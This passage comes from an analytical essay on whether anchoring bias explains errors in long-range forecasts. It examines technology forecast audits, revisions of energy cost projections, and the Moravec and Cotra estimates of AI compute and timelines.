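If that is the reason, it counts against one kind of anchoring, because forecasters anchored on the computers of 1967 should have done worst in the field that changed fastest. But the test is weak, since most of these forecasts gave no quantity. "Pervasive business use of computers" would have come true whether computers became a hundred or a million times cheaper, so Kahn and Wiener could have badly underestimated the change and still been right.

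The list also doesn't show whether the dates were anchored, because every item had the same deadline. An item that arrived in 1975 scored the same as one that arrived in 1999. Kahn and Wiener could be wrong only by expecting something too soon, so all their failures look like optimism.

They seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that for each item, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. They described the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. Muehlhauser therefore infers that they gave every item on the main list a better than 83 percent chance. On that reading, they expected at least twice as many successes as they got.

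Their method of choosing items could produce this result even without anchoring. Almost any proposed technology has at least one respectable person who expects it to succeed, so a list of technologies with such a supporter will contain many failures.

### Larger audits and the direction of error

Two larger audits used forecasts from many sources. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied similar methods to forecasts made ten years or more ahead, including those of Gordon and Helmer and of Kahn and Wiener. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and established what had happened for 435 of them.

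| | Albright | Fye and colleagues | Mullins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts analyzed | 100 | about 300 | 423 |
| Subject | Technology | Technology | Technology, economy, population, energy, environment, resources |
| Measure of success | Ratings by eight judges | Whether and when the event happened | Event within 30% of the forecast distance |
| Most accurate | Computers and communication | Quantitative methods, shorter distances | Trend analysis, compared with expert opinion |
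| Direction of date errors | Not measured | Early and late about equally often | Early and late about equally often |

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts for nearer dates were more accurate, while Mullins found no difference between forecasts for 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years ahead. These results are compatible, partly because Mullins left out short-range forecasts. Mullins also allowed larger errors for more distant dates, so equal success rates don't mean equal errors in years. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, whereas a forecast made 30 years ahead could be off by nine years in either direction.

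In both audits, forecasters were about as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early, whereas the founders' errors about machine intelligence ran strongly in one direction. This difference may arise because an auditor can calculate an error in years only for an event that has happened. Gordon and Helmer's panels expected people to have landed on Mars by 2000. That date was too early by an unknown amount, so an auditor can't include the error in an average. Suppose that out of ten forecasts, three events came sooner than predicted, three came later, and four still haven't happened although their predicted dates have passed. The six measurable errors are evenly split between too early and too late, even though seven of the ten dates were too early.

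Mullins's scoring rules also cause a problem for the RAND forecasts. Mullins's collection includes a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use "between 1972 and 1988". Those years are the quartiles of the science panel's answers, so they show how far the experts disagreed, and half of the answers lay outside them. But Mullins treated a stated range as the period in which the event had to occur, and measured errors in years from its midpoint. The midpoint here is 1980, five years later than the panel's median.

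Using the midpoint between the quartiles instead of the median would also make other RAND forecasts later. Gordon and Helmer found that if the median date was *x* years away, the quartiles were on average about 2*x*/3 and 5*x*/3 years away. The midpoint of those is 7*x*/6, so a median of 30 years becomes a forecast of 35. If the event arrived 32 years after the survey, the midpoint would be three years too late, although the panel's median was two years too early.

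### Anchoring can produce balanced errors

Even if early and late errors did balance, the forecasts could still be anchored, because an anchor pulls estimates toward itself from both sides. If forecasters started from a customary twenty years and moved only halfway toward the number of years the evidence supports, they would predict too late a date when the evidence supports less than twenty years and too early a date when it supports more.

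| Distance the evidence supports | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years | 5 years too late |
| 20 years | 20 years | none |
| 40 years | 30 years | 10 years too early |

These forecasters' bias depends on how far ahead they predict. Events predicted to be 15 years away take 10 on average, and events predicted to be 30 years away take 40, so the actual times are twice as spread out as the forecasts. Simply counting the errors could suggest that the forecasters had no bias, because one forecast was early, one was late and one was correct.

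Forecasters who know very little should keep their dates close together, since they have no good reason to say that one technology will take much longer than another. If they do this sensibly, events that they expect in 30 years will still take about 30 years on average. A researcher could check this by plotting how long events took against how long they were predicted to take. A slope of 1 would suggest that forecasters had spread their dates about as widely as their knowledge justified. A slope above 1 would suggest that they had kept their dates too close to some central figure, though it wouldn't show where they got the figure. Leaving out events that haven't happened would make the slope too low, because it would remove many of the longest times.

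Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's audit for Open Philanthropy, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One reason is that Mullins read every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which leads to odd verdicts when the forecaster meant something else. Muehlhauser found many similar limitations in other audits, including those by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti in 2018.

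Some of Muehlhauser's objections concern the old forecasts themselves. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge, and even precise ones can be hard to check. In 1967, for example, someone forecast the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, which matters because getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who was 50 percent sure of each but a poor one for someone who was 90 percent sure.

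Successful forecasts are also hard to judge, because a forecaster can be right every time by predicting only obvious things, and nobody in the 1960s asked a comparison group of ordinary educated people the same questions. Mullins found that all the forecasting methods did better than uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by how Mullins modeled the guessing. Psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasts avoid most of these problems, but the results published in 2005 mainly covered periods of five years or less.

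### What would reveal the cause of an error

Muehlhauser also points out that few audits can show why one group of forecasts was more accurate than another, because nobody randomly assigned forecasters to methods. The same limit applies to anchoring, since an audit measures how far a prediction was from the outcome, not what caused the error.

RAND's population panel shows why it is hard to tell from a forecast and its outcome alone whether anchoring caused the error. The panel's median forecast implied about 5.1 billion people in 2000, up 65 percent from 1963, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Anchoring on the 1963 population would have produced an error in the same direction. But the panel's members had explained that they expected birth rates to fall as more people accepted birth control, so their forecast was well below a simple projection of past growth. They misjudged something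 they had explicitly considered.

Each person's answers in every round would be the most useful extra information. Gordon and Helmer reported something like this only for the war panel, where they compared the first and last answers of people who had replied both times. None of these people had raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years, and the typical person had cut it by a fifth. The panel's median was 10 percent both times. Its quartiles had fallen noticeably, but the panel's membership had changed, so only the individual answers could show that people had become more optimistic.

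With individual answers, a researcher could calculate each person's weight of advice, the fraction of the distance they moved toward the group median. Someone who first said 2010, saw a median of 1995 and then said 2004 moved 6 of the 15 years, a weight of 0.4. The researcher could then compare the dates with what happened. If the feedback passed on real knowledge, the later dates should be closer to the truth. If people merely gathered around a number, they would agree more without becoming more accurate. The IQ question fits the second pattern, since the panel's range narrowed while its median moved five years further from the right answer, but one question with a changing panel proves little.

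A record of what forecasters had read would also help. RAND's first questionnaires asked people whether they knew of any tables or analyses useful for making projections. If Gordon and Helmer had also asked which dates people had seen for each item, a researcher could check whether those who had seen an early date gave earlier answers. Even then, the reading could be a result of the forecast rather than its cause, because people who expect a technology soon may be more likely to read about it.

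Only an experiment would settle that. The organizers of a Delphi survey could randomly assign half the panel to see the year 1985 and the other half to see 2005. If the two halves' median forecasts were then seven years apart, the anchoring index would be 7/20, or 0.35. To measure bias alone, the organizers would have to tell the panel that the year was chosen at random.

Most of RAND's experts gave a date for each technology only once or twice, too few times for the revision test. Organizations that forecast a quantity such as the cost of energy every year leave a much longer record of their earlier forecasts and the outcomes.

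## Energy cost forecasts revised over time

Energy costs are the best available field test of anchoring. Energy agencies, laboratories and panels of experts forecast the same costs every few years, and developers learn each year what solar and wind farms actually cost to build. Researchers can therefore see before 2050 whether a forecast for that year is running too high or too low. If forecasters anchor on current costs, their forecasts should repeatedly turn out too high while costs are falling and too low while costs are rising.

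Most of these forecasts are for the levelized cost of electricity, which is the cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime divided by the electricity it produces. Others are for the capital cost, the price of building one kilowatt of capacity.

### The wind surveys of 2015 and 2020

Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked wind experts to estimate the levelized cost of a typical project in 2020, 2030 and 2050 (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). Each expert gave a middle estimate, a low estimate with a 10 percent chance that the cost would be lower, and a high estimate with a 10 percent chance that it would be higher. Wiser, Rand and colleagues repeated the survey five years later (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, 2021). The ranges in the table cover onshore wind, offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and floating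 offshore turbines. The yearly rates are calculated from the totals.

| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 163 of 482 invited | 140 of 645 invited |
| Starting cost | 2014 value supplied, which respondents could change | 2019 value that respondents had to supply |
| Expected fall by 2050 | 35–41% | 37–49% |
| Expected fall per year | 1.2–1.5% | 1.5–2.1% |

Between 2014 and 2019, the actual cost of onshore wind fell by 28 to 36 percent, depending on the source, or about 6 to 9 percent a year. It fell further in five years than the experts had expected in sixteen. Offshore costs fell by 28 to 49 percent. Both declines were much larger than the typical expert had expected even in the low-cost scenario. This doesn't prove that the experts were overconfident, because outcomes with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen, and onshore and offshore costs fell for many of the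 same reasons, so the two declines aren't independent evidence. But the experts who left a wider gap between their low and middle estimates made more accurate predictions.

In the 2020 survey, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were lower than in the 2015 survey by 43 percent for onshore wind, 54 percent for fixed offshore turbines and 45 percent for floating ones. Someone anchored on the 2015 forecasts would have revised them by less than the evidence warranted. The onshore forecast fell by more than the actual cost had, so the experts treated the whole unexpected fall in cost as permanent. That revision was arguably too large, since part of the fall came from low interest rates and cheap steel, which might not last. But the two surveys had partly different respondents, so the change doesn't show how far any individual revised their forecast.

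The experts changed their expected rate of decline much less, applying roughly the same percentage reduction as before to the new, lower cost. People anchored on a customary percentage would do this, but so would a sensible forecaster who had decided that the previous five years were exceptional.

### The baseline that nobody tested

The 2015 survey gave respondents a default value for the 2014 cost, which may have served as an anchor. About 80 percent kept it. Wiser and colleagues had tried to limit anchoring by asking for the low and high estimates before the middle one, so that respondents wouldn't start from their best guess and adjust too little.

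In 2021, Wiser and colleagues wrote that the default may have created anchoring bias, and that many respondents had probably kept it to save time. They removed it from the 2020 survey, but in their main text and methods they report no test of whether it had affected the forecasts. Comparing the two surveys can't show whether it did, because actual costs, the respondents and several questions had also changed. Comparing respondents who kept the default with those who replaced it can't show this either, because those who replaced it may have known more about costs.

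To measure the default's effect, the researchers would have had to show randomly chosen groups different starting costs, all within the range of published estimates, and compare their forecasts for 2050. If the forecasts differed in dollars but not in percentage change from the starting cost, the default would have affected the cost people started from but not how much progress they expected.

### Forecasting costs with a formula

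A formula has no psychology, so comparing its errors with those of experts gives some idea of how much psychology matters. Wright's law, which *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines as a power-law fall in cost with cumulative production, can be written as:

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever produced, C(x) is the cost of a unit at that point, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent, a figure known as the learning rate. A unit that costs $100 at the start will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten.

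Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters use, depends only on time:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−mt)

If cumulative production x grows at a steady exponential rate g, so that x is proportional to e^(gt), Wright's law also gives a steady exponential fall in cost, with m = bg, and the two laws make the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down, which only Wright's law takes into account. But a forecaster using Wright's law also has to predict future production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both formulas on past data and used the actual later production figures for Wright's law, which a real forecaster wouldn't have had. The errors of the two formulas were still highly correlated.

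In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with four methods based on these laws. They used each method to forecast 2019 costs from various starting years, none more than ten years earlier, and checked the forecasts against actual costs. The six technologies, listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen.

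Each forecast included a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The formulas' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges. The formulas' middle forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, one of the research centers involved. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that formulas are better in general, since the researchers could compare only a few technologies and some of the experts' ranges did contain the actual cost.

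The formulas probably did better partly because their forecasts allowed for more uncertainty. An earlier forecast in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, based on data from 1977 to 2009, put the cost of electricity from home solar systems in 2030 at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Few experts would give a range whose top is 27 times its bottom. The experts' ranges may have been narrow because they started from a best guess and adjusted too little, but they may also have avoided wide ranges for fear of looking ignorant.

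Both experts and formulas underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Formulas can't be anchored in the psychological sense, so something else must have caused at least the formulas' errors. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector.

Formulas also depend on human choices. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the cost of equipment for splitting water, found that forecasts using the same learning rate can differ materially depending on the modeler's other assumptions, such as whether experience in one region lowers costs in another.

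### Solar projections that were too cautious

The best-known mistaken energy forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes a yearly outlook. Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026) writes that the IEA's projections repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power over the previous 15 years. The trade publication pv magazine calls this a running joke in the solar industry and attributes the underestimates to the agency's historical ties to oil, gas and coal. It also reports that the research firm BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts of solar installations have averaged about 10 percent too low since 2011. BloombergNEF has no such ties and forecasts less than a year ahead, so neither fossil-fuel ties nor long forecast horizons can fully explain the errors.

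These are forecasts of how much solar power people will install, which policy directly affects. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* points out that official baseline projections assume existing policies, while governments have increasingly promoted renewable energy. If governments keep adding policies, an analyst who correctly works out what current policies imply will publish a number that is too low every year. The projections will then look anchored even if the analyst isn't. Using such a projection as a plain forecast is still a mistake, because after a few years its users could have predicted that more policies would follow.

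Cost assumptions were too cautious as well. Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of work by Way et al. (2022), reports that the large models used to study climate policy assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, but they fell by about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, a cost of $100 would fall to $77 at the assumed rate and to $20 at the actual rate. Some modelers had also set a floor below which costs could not go, but these floors were misleading reference points because actual costs repeatedly fell through them.

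*Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) compared actual costs with projections to 2050 from 40 studies published since 2020, with more than 150 scenarios between them. By the end of 2023, large solar plants cost about $500 per kilowatt on average, already within the range of $160 to $630 projected for 2050. Battery storage already cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour, less than the $125 to $180 in most projections for 2030. Projections for offshore wind were close to actual costs, so the wind experts of 2020 had some reason to doubt that the rapid decline of the previous five years would continue.

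According to the study, the projected capital cost of American solar plants in 2050 is 30 percent above the current cost. This seems to compare an American projection with a global average, even though solar construction costs vary by country. Solar prices had also just plunged after the price of polysilicon, the main raw material, collapsed. If solar prices recover, some of the projections will look less pessimistic.

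Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues traced some of the high projections to old data. An unusually high European projection of solar power costs used figures from a second study, which had taken them from a 2015 report. An IEA projection for batteries applied a plausible learning rate of 16 percent to costs from 2015, so it started too high and remained so. In both cases a published number influenced later forecasts for years, much as an anchor would. But the modelers had copied the number into a calculation rather than let it sway their judgment, and they could correct the mistake by updating the data.

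### The revision test applied to forecasts for 2050

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) publishes new cost projections every year. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues give its 2015 and 2024 forecasts for 2050, in 2024 dollars. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Forecast for 2050 | Made in 2015 | Made in 2024 | Total revision | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
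| Solar, capital cost per kW | $1,500 | $700 | −53% | −8% |
| Onshore wind, capital cost per kW | $2,200 | $1,200 | −45% | −7% |
| Offshore wind, capital cost per kW | $5,900 | $3,300 | −44% | −6% |
| Solar, electricity per MWh | $91 | $21 | −77% | −15% |
| Onshore wind, electricity per MWh | $51 | $26 | −49% | −7% |
| Offshore wind, electricity per MWh | $134 | $75 | −44% | −6% |

The revision test checks whether an observer could have predicted later revisions from earlier ones. All six totals here are downward, but they amount to only three cases, because a plant's capital cost is a large part of the cost of its electricity. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely and the three technologies were independent, all three would be downward one time in eight. Interest rates and energy policy affect all three at once, which makes that result even more likely.

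The test also requires the forecasts from the years in between. NREL would pass if it cut its solar forecast from $1,500 to $700 in a single year and then left it alone, but fail if it cut the forecast by about 8 percent every year. A failure could mean that its forecasters were anchored on their previous numbers, or that they were repeatedly surprised by new policies that their method excluded.

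### Anchoring, policy and nuclear power

Under Wright's law, a policy surprise can produce an error that looks like anchoring. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent, and expects two doublings in the next decade. The forecaster will predict that something that costs $100 today will cost $64. If governments then introduce subsidies and production doubles four times instead, the cost will fall to $41. The forecast is more than 50 percent too high, even though the forecaster gave no undue weight to the current cost.

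Over the long term, onshore wind costs fell by 10 to 20 percent for each doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 they fell by 35 to 46 percent per doubling. Faster building alone therefore can't explain why costs fell more than experts expected. Wiser and colleagues calculate that extrapolating the old learning rate would have been as inaccurate as the experts' forecasts. They point to other causes, including auctions that forced developers to compete on price and turbines that grew faster than expected. The experts had thought that turbine size would matter most, but almost half of the growth they expected between 2014 and 2030 happened in the first five years. Adjusting for interest rates and materials prices closed only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual costs.

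Auctions are also a policy change, so policy remains a strong explanation for wind, though it worked more through prices than through the number of turbines built. Anchoring could still have contributed if, for example, the experts anchored on the turbines of 2014 and so underestimated how quickly manufacturers would make bigger ones.

Offshore wind provides some evidence against anchoring on the recent past. Its costs rose from 2000 to 2014, and extending that trend would have meant predicting further increases. In 2015, the experts correctly predicted a fall, although they underestimated its size.

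While solar power got cheaper, nuclear plants in the United States became much more expensive to build during the 1970s and 1980s, even as the industry gained experience. A forecaster anchored on the current cost would have predicted too low a figure, and one who expected costs to fall with experience would have been even further off. A belief that all technologies get cheaper at a moderate rate would therefore produce errors in the same directions as anchoring, too pessimistic for solar power and too optimistic for nuclear. Nuclear forecasts would still distinguish the two, because an anchored forecaster would have predicted little change in costs, while a believer in steady progress would have predicted a fall.

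Experts may also hold back predictions that sound extreme. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast. This fear would keep published forecasts close to current costs whatever the experts privately believed. The explanation is less convincing for the 2020 wind survey, which kept individual answers confidential, because experts still expected costs to fall by about 2 percent a year.

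### Asking experts for something other than a cost

If experts are poor at estimating future costs, researchers could ask them about something they know better. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customized for each site. They then used past data on similar technologies to convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. The experts never had to adjust a current cost, so they had less opportunity to anchor on it.

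Sievert and colleagues checked the method against actual costs for concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels. The projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs. That is encouraging, but the experts gave their ratings after these technologies had become cheaper. Someone who knows how cheap solar panels have become may be more likely to rate their design as simple. A harder test would use ratings of a technology whose costs are still unknown.

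Another proposal addresses the policy surprises more directly by having technical experts forecast in several rounds, alternating with people who understand public policy and how new technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who had been briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who had received no help. The wind experts of 2015 could have used wider ranges, but a wider range can still miss the right answer, and the pilot doesn't show that briefed forecasters' ranges will miss it less often. The briefings could also introduce new anchors if they include someone else's numbers. A proper test would randomly assign experts to forecast with or without the briefings, then compare both groups' ranges with actual costs several years later.

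## AI forecasts calculated from the brain and from evolution

Human-level AI has never been sold, so forecasters can't learn from its falling cost as they can with solar power. Some have instead used the brain or evolution to estimate how much computation it would need, then extrapolated trends in computing to find the year when that much will be affordable. I. J. Good's lizard argument of 1962 also started from biology, but it didn't include a trend that could turn the comparison into a date. Such calculations are useful for studying anchoring because they show where each number came from.

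### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec developed the method over about 25 years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, started from the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job robot vision programs could already imitate:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
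3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec then plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900 and concluded that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s. He checked his brain estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat Garry Kasparov. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too, so the check rules out very few estimates.

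The table follows the account of his earlier estimates that Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave.

| When | Operations per second | Who would pay | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | An effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The buyer of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
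| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The buyer of a $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date moved about forty years later between 1974 and the mid-1980s, mostly because he changed his mind about who would pay. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the computation needed delays the date by five years, and waiting for the price to fall from about $3 billion to $10,000 adds another 27 years. Together these changes move the date from 1984 to 2016, close to the earlier of his two new dates. A forecaster anchored on 1984 would not have moved the date nearly so far.

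Accounts of Moravec's dates differ. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says he predicted human-level AI for 2010 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and later revised the date to 2040. The 2010 date probably refers to the most powerful supercomputers, which would match the brain's computing power long before a $10,000 machine did. By 2004, as Moravec noted, several supercomputers could already perform more than 10¹³ operations a second, his estimate for the brain in *Mind Children*, but nobody had a program that could make them think like people.

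### Cotra's reference points

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind. Modern AI systems must also be trained, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers called parameters, and this takes far more computation than running the finished system for a moment. Cotra (2020) therefore estimated the computation needed for training, in a report for Open Philanthropy called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She measured it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could raise the world economy's growth from about 3 percent a year to 30 percent.

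Despite their name, Cotra's "biological anchors" are reference points that she chose deliberately and gave reasons for. She weighed six hypotheses about how much computation it would have taken to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

| Hypothesis | What determines the training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 5% |
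| Short-horizon neural network | A network with about ten times the brain's computing speed, learning from tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The same computing speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Like the short-horizon network, but with tasks of hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same, with tasks of months or years | 15% |
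| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

The neural network hypotheses have 65 percent of the weight between them. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative system would need ten times as much, because human designs are probably less efficient. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training computation is then:

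F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP needed for each second of the system's experience, and P is the number of parameters. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience the system needs before it can learn whether it did well. K × P^α is the number of such experiences it needs, with α around 0.8. A network with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about six times as many experiences. It also needs about ten times the computation per second, so its training takes about 60 times as much computation.

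Cotra was least sure about the horizon length. A system that predicts the next word can learn from every word, while one that must master new skills over several months might learn only once in that time. A year has about 30 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from a second to a year adds about seven and a half powers of ten to the computation needed for training. This explains most of the gap between her lowest median for a neural network, about 10³¹ FLOP, and her highest, about 10³⁸.

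For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing systems needed much more experience than a person gets. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Even the raised figure seemed too low to her, since several companies could have afforded such a training run and would have had an enormous incentive to try it. For the same reason, she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount AlphaStar had used, and partly discounted everything up to 10²⁷.

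The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a system that compact, and supported this with a calculation about mice, whose genome is about the same size. She supposed that a network might need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as well as a person. If genome size determined the cost, training such a network would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, yet researchers had tried to build such systems without success.

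For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor was a tiny animal like a nematode worm, that 10²¹ of them were alive at a time, and that each performed 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra wrote that the lifetime and evolution hypotheses each start from a biological estimate and adjust it by a "relatively modest" factor. Tversky and Kahneman blamed errors on much the same procedure. Cotra left the evolution estimate unchanged, although she could think of ways to improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations. She did so partly because a lower estimate would have fallen below the one for the long-horizon network, which felt strange to her. She may have adjusted too little, but this can't have affected the forecast much, because the hypothesis had a weight of only 10 percent.

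### From computation to a date

To get a date, Cotra also had to forecast how much computation developers could afford and how efficiently they would use it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out Cotra's assumptions. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, and would eventually level off at 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis.

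Her best guess was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the six hypotheses was right.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Alexander argues that Cotra was right to expect progress to come mainly from more computation, and that her forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close. Her main error was in forecasting the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In the table, the observed figures come from the research group Epoch AI. The assumed figure in the second row is calculated from the other two.

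| Yearly growth | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from better algorithms | × 1.3 | × 3.0 |
| Physical computation in the largest training run | × 2.8 | × 3.6 |
| Effective compute | × 3.6 | × 10.7 |

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵, which is near the middle of Cotra's range for neural networks. Effective compute then has to grow by twelve powers of ten:

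At the assumed growth: 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years

At the observed growth: 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032, even though the estimate of what transformative AI requires stays the same. Correcting only the gain from algorithms shortens the time from 22 years to 13, and correcting physical computation as well shortens it to 12. The example is simpler than Cotra's calculation, in which growth slowed over time. She expected spending to double about every six months until 2025 and about every two years after that, which is one reason her median was later than 2042.

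### The halving times Cotra used as "anchoring points"

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also cited a 13-month halving time for software that solves certain mathematical planning problems. According to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's summary for Cotra, an older study by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months across six fields.

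She took these halving times as "anchoring points" and lengthened them because researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, while nobody could yet measure progress toward transformative AI, and because transformative AI might need advances on several problems at once. She added that some readers would think it more reasonable to shorten the halving times.

| | Halving time | Yearly gain |
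|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers | 16 months | × 1.7 |
| Cotra's assumptions | 24 to 42 months | × 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Later estimate | About 8 months | × 3.0 |

Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction from the measured figure of 16 months, because her estimate and the later one lie on opposite sides of it. If she had anchored on 16 months and adjusted too little, her estimate would lie between 16 months and the true value. The measured figure was also a poor estimate. In the example of twelve powers of ten, using it unchanged would have given 18 years. Cotra's slower assumption adds about four years to that and the later estimate subtracts five, so more than half of the error from algorithms would have remained even if she had not adjusted.

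The 16-month figure may still have acted as an anchor by making eight months seem too extreme to consider. But it was also the best measurement available, so an unbiased forecaster would have stayed fairly close to it too. We can't distinguish these explanations from the report alone, because we would need to know what Cotra would have assumed if the only published study had found eight months.

Cotra's adjustment turned out to be mistaken, but it was reasonable given the limited data she had in 2020. She expected unusually fast progress on a narrow task. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, because researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve.

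The small amount of uncertainty she allowed for is harder to defend. According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organization Apollo Research, objected that the calculation used single values for the most important trends instead of ranges. A range of halving times from eight months to four years would have covered most of the evidence on both sides. In the simplified example, that range gives anything from 13 to 23 years, which makes an early date much more likely. Tversky and Kahneman would have expected such narrow limits from someone who starts with a best guess, but a modeler may also choose single values to keep a spreadsheet manageable.

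Even the threefold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more".

### The same calculation with superforecasters' numbers

Hadshar redid Cotra's calculation using other people's forecasts of the trends, but kept Cotra's estimates of the computation needed. The forecasts came from a 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, about computing prices, spending on AI and progress in image classification. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, and Hadshar used their median answers.

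The median date became about 2090, forty years later than Cotra's median of 2050, mainly because of the superforecasters' spending forecasts. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and their forecasts implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. By mid-2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was already higher than their forecast for 2024.

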